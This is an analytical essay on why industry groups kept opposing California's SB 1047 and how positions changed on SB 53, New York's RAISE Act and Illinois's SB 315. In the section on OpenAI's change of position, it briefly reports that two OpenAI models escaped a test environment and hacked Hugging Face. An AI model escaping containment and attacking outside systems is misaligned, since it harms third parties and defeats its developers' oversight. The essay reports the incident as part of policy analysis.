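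A company can also gain from a bill, for example if the bill makes competitors do something the company already does. The company might then support the bill without any concession. Nobody can measure these quantities for a real company, and the loss should include the risk that other states will copy the law. The model is useful mainly as a warning that continued opposition doesn't show a concession was worthless.

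### Rival explanations

The explanations below can all be partly true, since different opponents had different reasons. But they make different predictions about later bills.

| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Opponents reject any state law on AI safety | They oppose a state bill even if it creates no liability |
| Opponents mainly fear liability for harm | They soften when a bill leaves it out |
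| The concessions were too partial | Much deeper cuts win neutrality or support |
| The concessions came too late | Early changes win more than late ones |
| Associations follow their most opposed members | Companies accept a bill while their associations still object |
| The amendments were aimed at legislators | Lawmakers' votes change even if lobbyists' positions do not |

Participants' accounts from 2024 support several of these explanations at once. Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat in Congress, said after the amendments that the "problematic core concerns remain". As quoted by the blog From the New World, she objected to thin evidence for the bill, liability for what others did with a model, arbitrary thresholds and state action on risks that the federal government should handle. Wiener could have met her objection to liability, but not her objection to state action. The blog described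 the concessions as far too small and compared the amended bill to nuking Silicon Valley twice instead of three times.

Wiener thought some opponents were never bargaining. In a 2024 interview with Lawfare, he praised critics who engaged constructively but said others had spread "fear tactics and misinformation". He singled out people at Andreessen Horowitz who kept telling developers that the bill would send them to prison. If he was right, no amendment would have won those opponents over. His view also suited him, since it blamed the other side for the failed negotiations.

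Calvin presented the August amendments as a response to "productive conversations" with industry, academics and open-source developers. He did not describe them as a way to win votes, but a bill's sponsor would be unlikely to state that purpose publicly, so his account does little to rule it out.

### SB 53 and the trade associations

In January 2025 Wiener introduced a new bill, SB 53, which at first covered only whistleblowers and CalCompute. In July he amended it to add duties for AI developers. His office's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* attributed the amendments to the recommendations of an expert group that Newsom had convened after vetoing SB 1047. Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after the veto (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, 2025).

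SB 53 was much narrower than SB 1047. It required the largest developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, report serious incidents and avoid misleading the public. The maximum fine was $1 million per violation. It did not make developers liable for catastrophes, ban the release of dangerous models or require the ability to shut a model down. Wiener said the law focused on transparency instead of liability (Nolan, 2025, *California governor signs landmark AI safety law*).

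The list of opponents was also shorter. In June 2024, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed 21 organizations against SB 1047, including two that opposed it unless amended. For a hearing on September 11, 2025, the committee (2025) listed nine against SB 53, all of which had been on the earlier list.

| Organization | SB 1047, June 2024 | SB 53, September 2025 |
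|---|---|---|
| California Chamber of Commerce | Oppose | Oppose unless amended |
| Computer and Communications Industry Association | Oppose | Oppose unless amended |
| Insights Association | Oppose | Oppose unless amended |
| TechNet | Oppose | Oppose unless amended |
| Chamber of Progress | Oppose | Oppose |
| Consumer Technology Association | Oppose | Oppose |
| Los Angeles County Business Federation | Oppose | Oppose |
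| Silicon Valley Leadership Group | Oppose | Oppose |
| BSA | Oppose unless amended | Oppose |

Four associations softened their position, four kept it and one hardened it. BSA's change may be clerical, because the summary in the same analysis names only two outright opponents. The absence of the Civil Justice Association of California, which seeks limits on lawsuits, is more informative, because a bill that created no liability for disasters gave it little reason to object.

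The four softened positions are evidence that these groups would not oppose every state law on AI safety. In the passages that committee staff quoted, the Chamber, TechNet and the Computer and Communications Industry Association asked for specific changes rather than asking California to leave the subject to Congress. The changes included 60 days to correct violations, better protection of trade secrets and a clear statement that developers had no duties for models that unrelated companies had substantially modified.

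That last request suggests that the associations still worried about responsibility for other people's changes, even without liability for disasters. They also called a $1 million fine "excessive" for a paperwork error. The July 2024 version of SB 1047 could have allowed a fine of $10 million or more for such an error. An association can always find something in a bill to criticize, so the change from "oppose" to "oppose unless amended" is better evidence of how much it objected to the bill than the strength of its language is.

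### What Wiener's September cuts won

Wiener cut SB 53 heavily on September 5, 2025, "to address opposition concerns", according to the committee's analysis, which lists 13 changes. He dropped outside audits, which would have started in 2030, and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. He also raised the revenue threshold for the full duties from $100 million to $500 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, and removed the Attorney General's power to change which developers the law covered.

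The Chamber and its allies thanked Senator Wiener for "meaningful improvements" but still opposed SB 53 unless he amended it further. Their letter discussed the September 5 text, so this was not an outdated position. They had already taken the same position by July, according to the earlier analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). The bill's original design therefore seems to have softened their opposition more than the later cuts did.

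This comparison is more informative than most because it involves the same associations and the same bill within two months. It counts against the theory that Wiener's concessions on SB 1047 merely came too late in the session. In July 2025 these associations had already named changes they wanted, and they still did not become neutral when he made some of them. The comparison is consistent with the theory that the concessions were too partial, but that theory is hard to disprove because one can always say that an opponent would have dropped its opposition if the author had cut a little more from the bill.

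Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on September 8, three days after the cuts. Despite the timing, the company's own statement makes it doubtful that the cuts won the endorsement. Anthropic said it wanted developers to give more detail about their tests and regulators to be able to update the rules. Wiener had just simplified the disclosures and removed the Attorney General's power to update the law's scope, so at least two of the cuts went against what Anthropic wanted.

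The company's broader explanation fits the record better. It praised SB 53 for using disclosure instead of the previous year's "prescriptive technical mandates." The new bill also met three of the four requests that Wiener had refused in 2024. It gave developers 15 days to report most incidents, did not make cloud companies check their customers, and excluded lawful federal activity from its definition of catastrophic risk. The fourth request concerned whistleblowers. SB 53 protected only employees responsible for safety work, but they could still report serious dangers as well as violations.

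Anthropic also had something to gain from SB 53. It said the bill would formalize what it already did, and warned that without a law, competition might lead companies to cut back their safety and disclosure programs. In the bargaining model, Anthropic lost little from the bill or even gained. But it had proposed making developers liable for catastrophes in 2024, so fear of liability does not explain its move from cautious approval to endorsement.

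### Other developers and lawmakers on SB 53

No other large developer is known to have endorsed the bill before Newsom signed it, but the public campaign against it was much milder than in 2024. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* reported that technology companies were "still quietly pushing back". The model predicts this quiet opposition when a bill still burdens a company but no longer enough to justify a public campaign.

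Meta called the signed law, SB 53, "a positive step", according to Nolan. *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI's dangers* reported that a Meta spokesperson had also told TechCrunch it needed some improvement. In 2024, Meta had said SB 1047 fundamentally misunderstood AI. Its milder view of SB 53 fits the explanation based on liability for misuse, because SB 53 put far fewer duties on companies that release open models.

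OpenAI did not endorse SB 53, but it said it was "pleased" that the law created a path toward "harmonization with the federal government". Its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, had asked for something like this in the August 2025 letter, a month before the bill passed. By September, the bill let California's Office of Emergency Services recognize federal rules or guidance at least as strict as the state's. OpenAI had also wanted voluntary agreements and the European Union's code of practice to count, but they would not. Still, this is a rare case in which a company requested a change, got a version of it, and then praised it.

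Andreessen Horowitz remained opposed. Its head of government affairs, Collin McCune, warned that the law could squeeze out startups and lead to "a patchwork of 50 compliance regimes", Nolan reported. Neither removing liability nor setting a $500 million revenue threshold resolved that objection, although the threshold exempted almost every startup from most of the duties. The firm's opposition to state regulation of AI developers explains its position better than any particular clause does.

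Dean Ball, who had rejected the amended SB 1047, called SB 53 a "victory for reasonable voices". In *SB 1047 is Amended*, he had objected mainly to a new regulator, safety standards that did not exist yet, and liability, all of which SB 53 avoided. Ball had admitted in 2024 that he might be reacting against any compromise, so his approval is good evidence that a sufficiently different bill could satisfy a firm critic.

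Lawmakers' votes changed much less. The Senate passed the final version of SB 53 by 29 votes to 8, compared with 30 to 9 for SB 1047. It had passed an earlier version of SB 53 by 37 to 0, before Wiener added duties for developers. Some senators seem to have opposed any such duties, however light. The comparison between the two bills is rough because the 2024 election changed the Senate's membership, but it does not suggest that Wiener could have won many more senators by weakening SB 1047 further.

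Newsom's support was the larger difference, and it makes the other comparisons harder to interpret. The expert group gave developers reason to expect that he would sign a bill based on its report. Fei-Fei Li, an AI researcher who had opposed SB 1047, helped lead the group. According to Transformer, the group's report largely repeated the policies Newsom had vetoed but contained no serious discussion of liability. When a governor is likely to sign a bill, fighting it does less to lower the chance of enactment. If fighting lowers that chance by 0.04 instead of 0.3, even a company facing a loss of 100 would spend 5 to save an expected 4, so it would give up without any concession.

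### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, began as a stronger bill. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and set fines of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeat violations. Trade groups such as NetChoice failed to stop the bill in the legislature, then lobbied Governor Kathy Hochul to reject it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Groups Ramp Up Lobbying With NY Gov. Hochul on AI Measure* (2025).

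Hochul, unlike Newsom, could use chapter amendments, in which a New York governor signs a bill after legislative leaders promise to pass agreed changes later. MultiState estimated that she had used them on about one in seven bills sent to her. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) reported that in December she crossed out the text of the RAISE Act and replaced it with wording nearly identical to SB 53. The sponsors resisted, and City & State New York (2025) described the result as California's law with a few changes to strengthen it.

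Hochul signed the act on December 19. The agreed changes removed the ban on releasing dangerous models and reduced the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. Lawmakers kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and won a new state office to oversee developers. OpenAI and Anthropic expressed support for the law, according to the privacy association IAPP.

The RAISE Act is the clearest evidence that late concessions can work. The changes came six months after the legislature passed the bill, but still in time for OpenAI and Anthropic to support the result. The deal was also conditional, although the condition applied to legislators, who had to accept the changes to get Hochul's signature. There is no public evidence that either company promised support in return for the changes.

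The two companies may also have wanted consistent state laws more than lighter ones. They already had to comply with SB 53, so a similar law in New York would cost them little extra. Transformer's *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act into an SB 53 copycat* called such a law largely redundant, except that New York's attorney general could also punish violations. Its sources said that Tech:NYC, the state's technology lobby, had preferred some of the RAISE Act's original wording to California's. On those points, Hochul's rewrite brought the two laws closer but did not give the lobby what it wanted.

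Assemblymember Alex Bores, one of the sponsors, blamed pressure from large technology companies for the rewrite. Fox News reported his claim that he was the target of a $100 million advertising campaign funded by industry leaders, including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. OpenAI still supported the final law. A company's official position therefore doesn't fully show what its leaders want, even when the company supports a law.

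### Illinois's SB 315

The best-documented case in 2026 of a bill being changed in exchange for industry support comes from Illinois. State Senator Mary Edly-Allen first sponsored a bill that would have required large AI companies to report safety incidents involving children and adopt child protection plans for some chatbots. She then switched to a narrower bill, SB 315, because of "recommendations and red lines" that emerged in negotiations, according to *Behind the scenes of Illinois' AI regulatory negotiations* (Moore, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic, which had both hired lobbyists in the state capital, took part in the negotiations and supported SB 315 when it appeared in May.

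It is not publicly known whose red lines they were. Anthropic had also supported the stronger child protection plan, so Edly-Allen did not need to drop it to keep that company's support. But she negotiated before introducing a bill that major developers were ready to support, while Wiener introduced SB 1047 and then spent six months amending it in response to critics.

More amendments followed within a week. Schweikert (2026) reported in *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* that they reflected requests from Anthropic, Senate Republicans, the state's emergency management agency and Secure AI, a nonprofit that supports regulation. They delayed a deadline from 2027 to 2028, specified who could carry out audits and made clear that the bill created no civil liability. They also gave developers more duties, including new fees. OpenAI and Anthropic had already announced their support, so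 these amendments could not have won it.

The amendments seem to have had more effect on legislators. John Curran, the Senate's Republican leader, had complained that nothing in the bill would stop his next-door neighbor from working as an auditor. Schweikert reported that the changes removed some Republicans' concerns about audits, and the Senate passed the bill 52 to 5. A representative of TechNet, a trade association, still objected that auditors would have to make subjective judgments without national standards. This difference is what we would expect if amendments are aimed at legislators.

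TechNet's position also supports the theory that associations follow their most opposed members. Anthropic, which belonged to TechNet in 2024, supported both SB 53 and SB 315, while the association criticized them. But TechNet might also have criticized the bills because most of its members, rather than a few, disliked them. Large developers sometimes disagree strongly. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reported that Anthropic disagreed with Google and OpenAI over a Massachusetts proposal to make large developers hire independent evaluators every four months, so no association could satisfy all three companies on that proposal.

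Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, after the Illinois House had passed it unanimously. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) called it the first state law to require outside audits of large developers. Wiener had removed audits from SB 53 ten months earlier, but OpenAI and Anthropic supported SB 315, which required them, so support did not simply rise as bills became weaker.

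### OpenAI's change of position

OpenAI went further in August 2026, when it asked California to strengthen SB 53. According to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026), two OpenAI models had escaped a test environment in late July and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The law did not require OpenAI to report this, but the company disclosed it anyway. OpenAI wanted the law to require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing.

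One of Wiener's concessions may have contributed to this gap. The July 2025 version of SB 53 covered any loss of control of a model that caused death, injury, or financial or property damage. The September cuts limited this to death and bodily injury. The earlier wording might have covered the Hugging Face hack if the hack damaged property. OpenAI may therefore have been asking California to restore part of what Wiener had conceded to opponents.

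In September 2026 OpenAI backed four more California bills and said it would keep supporting state legislation until Congress passed mandatory national rules. It still preferred national rules, as it had in 2024, but no longer treated that preference as a reason to oppose state ones. Two of the four bills dealt with AI audits. Newsom signed both over the objections of the Business Software Alliance, as Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reported.

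The hack is an obvious explanation for the August request, but not for OpenAI's support of the Illinois bill two months earlier. Fortune (2026) raised the less flattering possibility that stricter rules could hold back OpenAI's competitors. In either case, the company's own interests or its view of the danger had changed, and no lawmaker had won it over by weakening SB 53 further.

### What four bills can establish

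Four bills are enough to refute some sweeping claims. Anthropic and OpenAI have both supported several state laws on catastrophic AI risk, so not every large developer opposes all such laws. The RAISE Act changed after the legislature passed it and then gained support, which shows that concessions made after passage do not always fail.

Comparing the bills cannot show how much each explanation mattered. SB 53 dropped liability, the ban on dangerous models, the shutdown requirement and the customer checks together, so the effect of each omission on the Chamber's opposition cannot be separated. The governor was also more favorable to SB 53. The later bills were not independent tests either, because New York copied California and Illinois copied both. By 2026 developers were more used to regulation, and many wanted consistent state laws while Congress failed to act.

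All three later bills became law, so looking only at them makes successful compromises seem more common than they are. A fair test would also include bills that failed even after their authors weakened them. California's AB 2930, the 2024 bill on discriminatory algorithms, was one, but it concerned a different problem and different companies.

The most useful additional test would be a bill that combines liability for catastrophes with light duties before one occurs. If the Chamber opposed such a bill as strongly as it opposed SB 1047, but Anthropic supported it, liability would be the likely reason for the Chamber's opposition. Anthropic proposed roughly this combination in July 2024, but none of the three later laws adopted it.
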